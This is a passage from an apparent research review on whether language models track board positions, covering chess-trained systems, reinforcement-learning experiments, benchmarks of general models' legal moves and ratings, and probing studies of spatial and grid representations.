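| Pieces after further moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Moves after further moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after a pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

The first row shows little about the text model, because the position was already available from the chess network. The connection also has about 470 million trainable parameters, so it is far more powerful than a linear probe. The third row is more informative, because the combined system had to update the board itself, and it did so almost without error. But updating a known position over eight moves is much easier than tracking a whole game from its first move.

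The system learned to write explanations only after these stages. It started with several thousand examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, and then improved over seven rounds. In each round, it proposed three moves for a position and explained each resulting position. Another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Explanations were discarded if the chess engine Stockfish rated their main line worse than the system's first attempt. The system then trained on the rest.

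The system's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale and well above the ratings of the general models in the comparison. Each rating is estimated from only 32 games. The researchers also tried replacing the examples from GPT-5.6 Sol with ones a program assembled from Stockfish's analysis. With these examples, the system did better in each of the first four rounds for which they give ratings, so its strength did not depend on copying a large general model.

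Two ablations, in which the researchers left out part of the system, are the most informative results about a text model's starting point. The researchers tested both after the first examples of explanations and before the rounds of improvement.

| Version | Rating | No mistake on the first move of a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Position written out as text, no chess network | 514 | 9.7% |
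| Chess network, but no question stages | 514 | 1.3% |

The version without the chess network received the complete position in words and went through the same question stages. It still played terribly. Its rating was 514, the same rating the paper gives to a model that lost all its games. So the chess network must have supplied more than the position, probably its knowledge of threats and good moves. The comparison is imperfect, since removing the chess network also removes the large trainable connection. The last row shows that the text model couldn't use the chess network's knowledge until it had learned to read it.

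The choice of text model makes some difference. Accuracy on the hardest questions was about the same with Qwen3 as with SmolLM3, but fell to 79.8% with Gemma3. All three are general models of similar size, and the experiment doesn't identify why they differ in their ability to use borrowed chess knowledge.

QUEEN is strong evidence that a general model can play well with a specialised representation of the board, but weak evidence that it can develop such a representation itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts and its own explanations 3.61. The judge may have favoured its own writing, but the researchers acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

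### Rewards from a chess network

A chess network can also be used to train a language model solely by scoring its moves. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, applied reinforcement learning to three base models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each question contained a puzzle position in FEN and a list of all legal moves. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a move.

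In the main version, rewards were based on the chance of winning after each move, as estimated by a chess network with 270 million parameters. A second version rewarded only the correct move, and two of the three models learned nothing from it. The graded rewards usually worked better, since a model that never finds the best move can still learn that some of its moves are better than others.

Even with graded rewards, the models stopped improving once they solved between 25% and 30% of puzzles. Human-level play at 1800 Elo corresponds to about 66%, and the chess network that gave the rewards solves 95%. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained two of the models on about 1,000 examples of chess reasoning, written by OpenAI's o3, before starting reinforcement learning. The models wrote longer and more orderly analyses but still did not exceed the earlier limit, and Llama 3.1 did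 worse than it had without the extra training.

The researchers concluded that the models lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason, and tested this directly. In one test, a model received a FEN string and one to five moves, and had to write the FEN string of the resulting position. All six models, three base models and their chat versions, scored 0.0%. In another test, which asked for the better of two moves, the chat versions scored between 52% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers removed the list of legal moves from the puzzle questions, reinforcement learning had no useful effect.

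They attribute this to the models having seen too little chess during pretraining. Mathematics fills a large part of the training data, so reinforcement learning can build on existing skills there, but the models have almost no such skills in chess. They also found that the models learned well when moves were written in the usual notation, such as `Nf3`, and poorly when they were written as pairs of squares, such as `g1f3`. They suspect that the usual notation is far more common in the models' training data. If so, the models had learned something about chess text, but that knowledge depended on the notation.

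The tests are better evidence that the models lack usable chess knowledge than of why they lack it. A score of 0.0% on the board test means that no complete string was right, so a model that tracked every piece but miscounted the moves since the last capture would get no credit. The base version of Llama 3.1 scored 12.7% on the two-move test, where random choices would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. The same problem may have affected the board test. Most importantly, the researchers did not vary how much chess was in a model's training data, so their explanation based on pretraining remains a hypothesis.

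### How much chess has to come first

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied the amount of chess pretraining, though in specialised models. Networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on human chess games for different lengths of time. They then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally went through reinforcement learning on puzzles. Networks that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and those with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. This is what the explanation by Hwang and colleagues would predict, but these networks were trained only on chess, so the results don't show how much chess a general model needs among other text.

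The study also qualifies a stronger claim that Hwang and colleagues endorse, that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the network already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect when the network had 16 attempts at each puzzle. In the larger networks, it hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more than reinforcement learning did.

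A model can gain the missing knowledge after pretraining. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) started with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, which is closely related to a model that had stalled in the earlier experiments. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 120 million tokens, mostly positions paired with either the best move or the best sequence of four to six moves. The finished model did better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general model, on several chess tests. In one of them, the model had to choose a good move without being given a list of legal ones, the condition in which Hwang and colleagues' models had learned nothing.

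Experiments with Go had a similar result. When Ma and colleagues skipped training on Go examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, neither the chat models nor the models already trained on long mathematical reasoning reached the level of a beginner. In both games, a general model needed many examples before reinforcement learning could improve it much, and general reasoning ability did not make up for a lack of them.

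The kind of training example also matters, but the results differ between Go and chess. In Go, the model stayed below 50% when trained on the next move alone, but reached 88% with examples that spelled out candidate moves and continuations. In chess, Dionisopoulos and colleagues got strong play by training on the best moves alone. One difference is that their model always received the board, while the Go model received only a list of moves and may have needed the extra text to learn what those moves led to.

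After reinforcement learning, however, the chess model trained on single best moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. The model trained on sequences of moves played about as well, and its reasoning matched its choices. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that predicting several moves ahead teaches a model how the board changes, so that it can follow a line of play in writing. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not test whether the models' activations represent the board.

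## How well general models track the board and play

Most general models never go through the special training described in the previous section. They learn about chess from the games and chess writing in their ordinary training data. Researchers have tested these models by asking for the position after a list of moves, checking whether the moves they choose are legal, and measuring how well they play.

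Results depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers now train many chat models to do this at length, and users can often turn it on or off. A model that reasons in writing can write down the board after each move and read it back, so its success shows less about what its activations contained while reading the moves.

### Rebuilding the position from the moves

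The most direct test of tracking is to give a model a PGN transcript and ask for the FEN string of the final position. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) cite one such benchmark, Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN, as evidence that models fail to reconstruct the board over long sequences of moves. The whole string has to match, which makes the benchmark as strict as Hwang and colleagues' board test, where one wrong move counter was enough to fail.

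Counting wrong characters, as in the tests of ChessGPT, is too lenient. A board missing only one king has over 98% of its squares correct, but no game of chess could continue from it. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) therefore compared positions by the moves they allow. They played four random legal moves on the board the model had written down, then checked whether the same moves were legal on the true board. The score is the share of sequences that pass.

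The only model tested was GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, on 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. The average score was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. If each of the four moves were equally likely to pass, the pass rate per move would have fallen from about 88% to 35%. The averages could also come from a mixture of perfect boards and useless ones. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves, so GPT-4o clearly tracked much of the position early in the game but lost most of it later.

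Harang and colleagues also report that the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one even in long games, which is hard to reconcile with this. If almost every first move passed and only 1.5% of four-move sequences did, the later moves would have to fail about three times in four, and nothing about the second move makes it so much harder than the first. They may have measured the two quantities differently.

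A wrong FEN string also doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the position. *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, an early online post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, reports that ChatGPT could continue games fairly well with the right prompt but could not write FENs. The post leaves open whether such a model tracks the board but translates it badly, or chooses moves by rules of thumb without tracking the board. In another informal test, GPT-4 drew the position after a six-move opening but gave each row only seven squares. That mistake could have come from drawing the diagram, even if the model had tracked the pieces correctly.

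Newer models do much better at updating a position when they can reason in writing. *ChessQA* includes 11 tasks on the basic rules, three of which give the model a FEN string and between 1 and 15 moves and ask for the resulting board. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, answered 97% of the questions across the 11 tasks correctly. If each task has the same number of questions, it got at least 87% of the tracking questions right, even if all its errors were on those questions. Hwang and colleagues tested the six smaller models on a similar task with at most five moves, and none of them ever produced a correct string. However, tracking 15 moves from a known position is a much shorter task than tracking a whole game.

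### What happens when the board is hidden

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested models with and without showing them the board. They started from Lichess puzzles and played 14 random legal moves so that the positions would be new. Most questions included a text diagram of the board. For the memory questions, the model received a long sequence of moves without a board and had to answer questions about one side's captures.

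The table gives the share of wrong answers. The questions with the board shown were about simple relations between pieces, such as whether a piece is defended.

| Model | Long written reasoning | Wrong, board shown | Wrong, board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 47.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 22.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 28.0% | 29.2% |
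| GPT-5.4-mini | yes | 7.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no | 49.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 51.3% | 91.7% |

GPT-5.5 made no mistakes with reasoning on and failed most of the memory questions with it off. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the models could write up to 16,000 tokens with reasoning on and only 256 with it off. A model has little room to work through a long game in 256 tokens, so the rows without reasoning come closer to showing what a model can do from its activations alone.

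The memory questions probably don't require a model to track the whole board, since it can count captures without knowing where the remaining pieces are. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning got only 2.1% of the memory questions wrong, but it made ten times as many errors on questions where it could see every piece. There were only about 50 memory questions, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of several percent.

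Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning did far better than GPT-5.5 without it. Claude may track captures better internally, or it may have used its 256 tokens to work briefly through the problem while GPT-5.5 answered at once. The published error rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reading a board that is already there

Most chess tests for general models supply the position, so the model doesn't have to track anything. It still has to read the notation, and in a FEN string that means counting empty squares to find each piece.

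Wen and colleagues built 50 tasks with 3,500 questions, from the basic rules to choosing the best comment on a move. They tested 15 models without tools and gave the positions in FEN. GPT-5 got 79.3% right with reasoning and 44.0% without. DeepSeek V3.1 got 56.4% and 39.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 51.8% and 41.7%. "Without reasoning" is a looser condition here than in *HalluWorld*, since GPT-5 still wrote over 1,200 tokens per question on average, compared with about 9,100 with reasoning.

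Models could know the rules without judging positions well. GPT-5 with reasoning was nearly perfect on the rules but chose the right evaluation from five options only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On short tactical puzzles, all models averaged 17.4%.

Wen and colleagues read through GPT-5's wrong answers and found four common types of failure:

- It misread the board, for example by putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece.
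- It misjudged which moves were legal in a tactical sequence.
- It analysed the position correctly and then gave a different, worse move.
- It claimed that a question had no answer when one existed.

Only the misread boards are errors about the position itself. To see how much they mattered, the researchers added a plain list of where each piece stood. Overall performance improved significantly, even though the list only repeated information already in the FEN string. Some failures in other chess tests therefore probably come from misreading compact notation, a problem a person could avoid by setting up the pieces on a real board.

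The *HalluWorld* results also suggest that the format matters a lot. In one version of the test, Liu and colleagues added a FEN string to the diagram but swapped two of the pieces in it, to see whether the false information would mislead the models. On questions about legal moves, GPT-4o's error rate instead fell from 90% to 46%, and GPT-5.5's rate without reasoning fell from 26% to 8%. The slightly wrong string probably helped because these models read FEN much better than diagrams. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 had no trouble with the diagram, and the false string made it worse at predicting the effects of moves.

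### Legal moves in familiar and unfamiliar positions

General models rarely break the rules in common openings, but those positions may appear many times in their training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to separate memory of known positions from knowledge of the rules. They built three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The second contained new positions, which were reached by ten random moves from each side and did not occur in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

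Each model received a chess position as a FEN string and had to name the strongest move with a short justification. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) it lost compared with the engine's best move, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The last two columns show the average loss on legal moves alone, calculated by removing that penalty.

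| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini | Illegal moves, Claude | Loss per legal move, Gemini | Loss per legal move, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% | 12 | 13 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 136 | 318 |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% | 439 | 392 |

In familiar positions, Gemini and Claude play almost as well as the engine. After 20 random moves, Gemini's average legal move loses more than a pawn's worth of advantage, and Claude's loses about three pawns' worth. The older OpenAI models followed the same pattern but made errors more often. Over all three sets, GPT-3.5 gave an illegal move 75% of the time, GPT-4o 41%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 34%.

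Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence because the rules are the same in every position, but those rules can be harder to apply in some positions than in others. When pieces are placed at random, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most ordinary-looking moves illegal. Some of Claude's errors also had nothing to do with chess, because the researchers counted an answer as illegal if they could not extract a valid move from it. This happened in 14.4% of Claude's answers, nearly half of the 30% counted as illegal. It happened in under 0.5% of Gemini's answers, so Gemini's figures are the better guide.

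The positions reached by random moves avoid most of these problems because they could occur in a real game, and specialised models have a clear advantage on them. The Lichess model that Balogh and Jelasity tested made an illegal move in half of its games after 60 random opening moves. If it had to make about 75 moves per game, its error rate was around 1% per move. Gemini's rate was 8.2% after only 20 random moves, even though Gemini was given the full position and the Lichess model had to track it from the transcript.

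A basic limit of transformers is unlikely to explain general models' failures, even on the strangest boards. Mészáros and colleagues' specialised transformer is much smaller and also received FEN strings, but it made legal moves 90% of the time on its hardest boards. Those boards were different from the ones given to the general models, however.

More reasoning also helped on the random boards, cutting GPT-5's average loss from about 846 centipawns to 299. Since every illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, at most 30% of its moves can have been illegal, down from at least 70%. To do this, it used about 17,000 tokens per position, compared with only 3,400 in familiar positions.

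Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorised, because it reduced centipawn loss by 77% in familiar positions but by only 65% on random boards. Their conclusion depends on using percentages. In absolute terms, the loss fell by about 550 centipawns on random boards and by about 40 in familiar positions, where there was little room to improve. A model that only recalled known positions should not have improved so much on boards that had never occurred in a game.

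### The 2023 model that played well

The best-known evidence that a general model can play chess from a transcript comes from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. This model continues a text instead of taking turns in a conversation. When users gave it the PGN of a game in progress, it usually replied with a legal and sensible move. In tests against chess engines, it played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player and well above the 1300 to 1500 of the small Chess-GPT models.

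OpenAI's chat models of the time played much worse, including GPT-4, which was better at almost everything else. Chess ability therefore does not always grow with general ability. The result also suggested that training a model for conversation might damage or hide its knowledge of the game.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had about a dozen models play chess against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The open models, both base and chat, lost nearly all their games, even those with around 70 billion parameters. Conversation training could not fully explain the losses, because the open base models had not been through it. Dynomight considered several other explanations, including extra chess games in OpenAI's training data, a difference in network design, and dilution of the chess games by other data.

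In a second round of experiments, Dynomight changed the prompts. GPT-4o, which had lost badly, played better when given three short examples of the task. It improved greatly when told to write out the whole game again before giving its move. Fine-tuning on examples also helped, but adding a list of the legal moves made its play worse.

Copying out the game adds no information, but it places an unbroken PGN transcript, like those in the training data, immediately before the new move. The model can then continue the transcript instead of answering a question about it. A user had found something similar in early 2023. According to a comment on *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, ChatGPT got through a 28-move game without an illegal move when it had to restate the PGN on every turn. The user thought it played like a weak casual player with a much better opening.

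Dynomight concluded that OpenAI's models probably trained on more or better chess games than the open ones, and that the chat format makes it hard for the models to use what they learned. The first claim fits OpenAI's statement that it selected chess games for GPT-4's pretraining data. Neither claim is proven, because nobody outside OpenAI can vary how much chess is in its models' training data. But GPT-4o's improvement shows that a chat model can play far below its ability when the prompt doesn't resemble a game, so a low score in an ordinary conversation is weak evidence that the model has no usable representation of the board.

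### Playing strength since then

Later tests of playing strength mostly give the model the board, and their results vary so much that any comparison has to take the set-up into account. In Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues' *LLM Chess* (2025), the model can call one tool that shows the current board and another that lists the legal moves, but it receives no record of earlier moves. It therefore doesn't need to track the board or know the rules. Its opponent in the main test moves at random.

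Even so, non-reasoning models won only 0.7% of their games, compared with 45.4% for reasoning models. The non-reasoning models lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for instance by repeatedly naming an invalid action. Those that avoided such errors mostly drew. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which usually ran close to the limit of 100 moves per side. It could keep making legal moves but could not checkmate an opponent that was not trying to win. Saplin's *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes a game on the project's website in which the smaller GPT-4o mini finished with 18 points' worth of pieces and the random player with 16.

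OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won all 30 games at medium effort and 90% at low effort. Kolasani and colleagues then tested the low-effort version against a real chess engine and estimated its rating at 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average player.

A different competition, Kaggle Game Arena, gave o3 a rating 928 points higher. The competition, run with Google DeepMind, has models play each other using text alone, with no tools and no program checking their moves before they play them. In August 2025, the chess news site Chessdom reported on the competition's first ranking, which was based on at least 40 games between each pair of models. It gave o3 an estimated rating of 1686 and xAI's Grok 4 a rating of 1395. On a single scale, a player with a 928-point advantage would be expected to score about 99.5% against the other. But the two projects used different amounts of reasoning,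 prompts and rating scales, and only one hid the earlier moves, so the gap does not mean that o3 became that much stronger.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings in the Arena, well ahead of the previous generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Google makes these models and helps run the competition, but the chess results are easy to verify from the moves. Google also claims that the models' written thoughts reveal strategic reasoning, which is harder to check. Ma and colleagues' Go model often gave wrong explanations for good moves, so sensible comments about king safety don't show how a model chose its move.

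Informal games suggest that general models in ordinary use still played weakly at about the same time. In *LLMs vs Chess*, a talk for programmers, Ozsvald (2026) had GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7 and a DeepSeek model play six games each against Stockfish at level 0, and they lost all 24. By contrast, the larger Chess-GPT won most of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting with only the transcript as input. The opponents may not have been equally strong, because Stockfish's strength also depends on its version and thinking time, but the gap is large.

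Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests single moves instead of whole games. It contains 100 positions that a program created for the test, each with one best move. The games that produced these positions began with six random moves by each side, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Models receive each position as a FEN string and may write up to a million tokens. In December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

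The puzzles are also hard for people. Five players, most of them strong amateurs or better, each tried 20. The two best solved 15, and a player rated 2265 solved 10. With so few puzzles, a score of 75% is consistent with a true ability anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The sample was also harder than the full set, with AI models scoring 5.4 percentage points lower on it on average. A model below 40% was therefore behind most of these players, but not hopelessly so. Epoch AI revised the test in October 2026 and reran the available models. Scores were broadly similar, which suggests that the earlier low results did not come mainly from the faults it had corrected, such as models running out of tokens before they answered.

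None of the studies with detailed error rates includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so these studies are a poor guide to what those models can do, especially with reasoning turned on. The closest published evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. The model turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for recording the state.

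The software around the model greatly affected this result. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up. A model that can do this in a new game could presumably also keep a written record of a chess position, which would let it track the game reliably even if its activations did not contain an accurate board after the moves alone.

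### How strong a specialised network can be

A specialised chess transformer with 270 million parameters shows how much general models could still improve. Its training data consisted of about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish estimated the value of every legal move in each position, about 15 billion moves in all, and the network learned to predict those estimates. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

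No general model in the tests above came near that level, although differences between rating scales make the exact distance unclear. The specialised network is far smaller than the leading general models, so, as with Go, a shortage of parameters can't explain their weaker play. The specialised network learned from an enormous amount of instruction from a stronger player. The games in a general model's pretraining data are mostly human games, and nothing in pretraining rewards a better move than the one the human chose.

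The comparison is much less informative about the board itself. The specialised network receives the current position and never has to work it out from a transcript. It also can't choose an illegal move, because it only compares the values of moves that a chess program has already found to be legal. The same is true of Leela, the specialised baseline used by Pleiss and colleagues, which made no illegal moves in their 1,500 positions. For tracking and legality, Chess-GPT and the other models trained on transcripts are the fairer standard, even though they play much worse chess.

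## What has been found inside general models

The tests in the previous section measured what general models write, which does not reliably show what they represent internally. Probes and interventions can show more, but only if the developer has published the model's parameters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in versions much smaller than the leading commercial models.

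### No direct test with chess or Othello

The most direct test would be to give an open general model transcripts of ordinary games, fit linear probes to its activations, and compare their accuracy with that of probes fitted to Chess-GPT or Othello-GPT on the same games. No such study seems to have been published. Six searches of preprints and one of the wider web in October 2026 found no study that probed a general model for chess or Othello positions without first training it further on the game, but the searches were not exhaustive and may have missed one.

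Recent papers that review earlier work also mention no study that looked inside a general model without first training it on the domain. The board probes that Walker and Lyons cited in May 2026 all examined models trained on game transcripts. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) lists five studies of Othello and one each of chess, checkers and mazes, all of which looked inside networks trained on the domain in question. The list includes Yuan and Søgaard's study, which used general models but trained them on Othello first.

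Limited access partly explains the gap. Harang and colleagues, who judged GPT-4o by its answers alone, explain that probing requires access to a model's internal states, which can also be hard to interpret and differ between models. Outside researchers lack this access to GPT-4o but have it for Llama and Qwen. Researchers may also have expected to find little in open models, since most of them play chess badly.

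### Tic-tac-toe boards in the prompt

The closest study of a board game is *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), which examined three chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. Each prompt contained the current board, so the models didn't have to track the state of the game. The results from before the reinforcement learning still show what an ordinary chat model represents when it reads a board.

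Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on ordinary web text so that the features would reflect concepts already in the model. They then reduced the rewritten activations to a simple map and measured how cleanly its main axis separated boards with different properties. The table gives this measure, an F-statistic, for a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Higher values mean cleaner separation.

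| Property of the board | Before training on the game | After training on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as a threat to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

The original chat model separated boards mainly by whose turn it was. Training on the game made how far the game had progressed more prominent, while strategy and symmetry remained less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training only changed which of these concepts dominate, without adding or removing information about them.

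A low value in the table doesn't mean the information is missing, because a probe might find it along another direction. The properties also describe the board as a whole, so they don't show whether the model correctly encodes the mark on each of the nine squares.

The original models chose a best move in only 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the right format. A player choosing legal moves at random would find a best move about 39% of the time in positions with five or more options, so the models must often have given illegal or unusable answers. After training, the scores rose to between 27% and 76%. The best model's score still dropped from 73% to 44% when the researchers showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words. *HalluWorld* also found that format affected results in chess.

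Nagar and Tan also tested boards that no legal game can reach. Probes told these apart from ordinary boards perfectly at every layer, but the trained models still chose moves as usual. Nagar and Tan regard this as an example of models encoding information they don't act on. It is a weak example, because the prompt asked for a move, and filling an empty square is a sensible reply even on a board with too many crosses.

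### Places, dates and objects

The best-known evidence of structured representations in a general model comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which studied Llama-2, an open general model. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could recover, reliably across different prompts, the coordinates of cities and landmarks and the dates of historical figures and events from the model's activations. So training on mixed text can produce linear representations of a domain's structure, even when nobody chose that domain for the model to learn.

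However, a map of the world is very different from a chess position. Paris stays in the same place, so a model can learn its location from thousands of documents and recall it whenever the name appears. Most chess positions beyond the opening are new, so the model has to work them out from the moves. Approximate answers also count for more with coordinates, since a probe that reads only a city's country can place the city roughly right, but one that places a knight one square off is wrong.

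Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied object positions that the prompt defines. They gave a chat version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, and non-linear probes did no better.

The probing task was easy because the sentence already contains the relation. A probe could succeed even if the model only carried the word "above" forward to the end of the sentence. Working out a chess position is more like reading that a cup is above a table and a book is left of the cup, and then inferring where the book is relative to the table.

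The researchers therefore also examined how the directions for different relations fit together. In a true spatial map, "left" should be the opposite of "right", and "above" plus "left" should give the direction for "diagonally above and left". They checked this in the full activations, and again after reducing the activations to the few dimensions that varied most. In the table, 0° means a perfect fit and 90° means no relation.

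| Relation tested in a late layer | Full activations | Reduced activations |
|---|---|---|
| Left is the opposite of right | 15° | 5° |
| Above is the opposite of below | 63° | 12° |
| In front is the opposite of behind | 84° | 6° |
| Two directions add up to the diagonal (average of four) | 67° | 6° |

The reduced activations fit the spatial account very well, but the full activations fit it well only for left and right. Close matches are easier to get in a few dimensions than in thousands, although angles as small as 6° would still be unusual by chance. Most likely, the model has a small spatial component alongside much else that distinguishes these sentences.

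Tehenan and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the direction for a spatial relation to its activations. They counted a success if the output then contained the word for that relation, and they conclude that the model uses these directions when it makes predictions. But adding the "above" direction could simply make the word "above" more likely, without changing the model's representation of where an object is. The interventions on Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT were more demanding tests, because editing a disc or pawn had to change which other moves the model treated as legal.

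### A map built from the prompt

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a more board-like test, in which a model has to infer an invented map from a list of words. They assigned everyday words at random to the points of a network, such as a square grid. They then moved repeatedly from one point to a random neighbour and gave the model only the words along the way. On a grid of fruits, the prompt might begin "lime, fig, lime, cherry, plum", and the model has to infer that lime is next to both fig and cherry.

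As the list gets longer, the model's activations for neighbouring words become more alike, until their arrangement resembles the hidden grid. The usual measure of this is the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i and h_j are the average activations for two words, and A_ij is 1 if the words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore small when neighbours have similar activations. Researchers divide it by the same sum over all pairs, so that the score doesn't fall merely because all the activations have shrunk.

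This is closer to board tracking than the geography results are, because the model can't have memorised a random layout. Its parameters don't change while it processes the prompt, so whatever it learns about the grid must be in its activations. But the fruits never move, so once the model has inferred that lime is next to fig, this stays true for the rest of the prompt, whereas every move in chess changes the position.

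The result may also have a simpler explanation. Neighbours on the grid appear next to each other in the list, and attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. If the activations for "lime" always contain a trace of the word before it, they will come to resemble those for "fig" and "cherry" even if the model has not represented a grid. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the model with a procedure that only blends each word with the ones before it.

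### Having a map without using it

If a model builds a map of the grid, it should be able to answer questions about it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using chat versions of three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model. They call a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response and "inert" if it is present but does not. An inert representation of a board could be decoded, but the model would not use it to respond.

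In the first experiment, the model only had to continue the path with a word that could come next. It did this reliably when the list of words was at the start of its own reply. It struggled when the same list was in the user's message and it had to start a new reply, even though its activations reflected the grid at least as well. The two setups differed only in a few tokens between the list and the answer, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Longer lists didn't help.

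Lepori and colleagues' result suggests that a chat model can hold information about a sequence it has just read and still fail to use that information when it begins its reply. This may explain why GPT-4o played chess much better after copying out the game, which put the transcript in its own reply.

The second experiment required the model to use the map in a new way. After the list, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid, and asked the model to complete another pair. On 4×4 grids, models reached about 40% accuracy at best. For a rule that moves only one square, a program that picks any neighbour of the given word from the list would score 33%.

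Lepori and colleagues checked whether the rule was too hard for the models. When they replaced the list with the coordinates of every word, some models answered more than 75% of the questions on 4×4 grids correctly. These models could therefore often apply the rule to a map they received in writing, but not to one they had to infer. They may have struggled with inferred maps because their activations for a word reflected the grid less accurately when the word appeared in the pairs, where they needed the map, than when it appeared in the list.

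Writing out their reasoning helped models only partly. The tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, which were among the leading models of 2025. These models did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the hidden structure, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, although an answer could pass this test even if it put every word in the wrong place.

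### What worked examples change

Matsutani and colleagues found that the open models could do better, without any change to their parameters, when complete worked examples came before the question. Each example had its own list of words, pairs and correct answer. The examples used the same shape of grid as the question but placed the fruits differently, so the model could not copy an answer from them. Three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had to find the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. Their accuracy rose with the number of examples on all five grid shapes tested. Examples with other shapes of grid also helped.

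The researchers then checked whether the examples had improved the map. Their linear probe reduces the activations for each fruit to a point z, usually in two dimensions, and estimates the probability that fruits u and v are neighbours as

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

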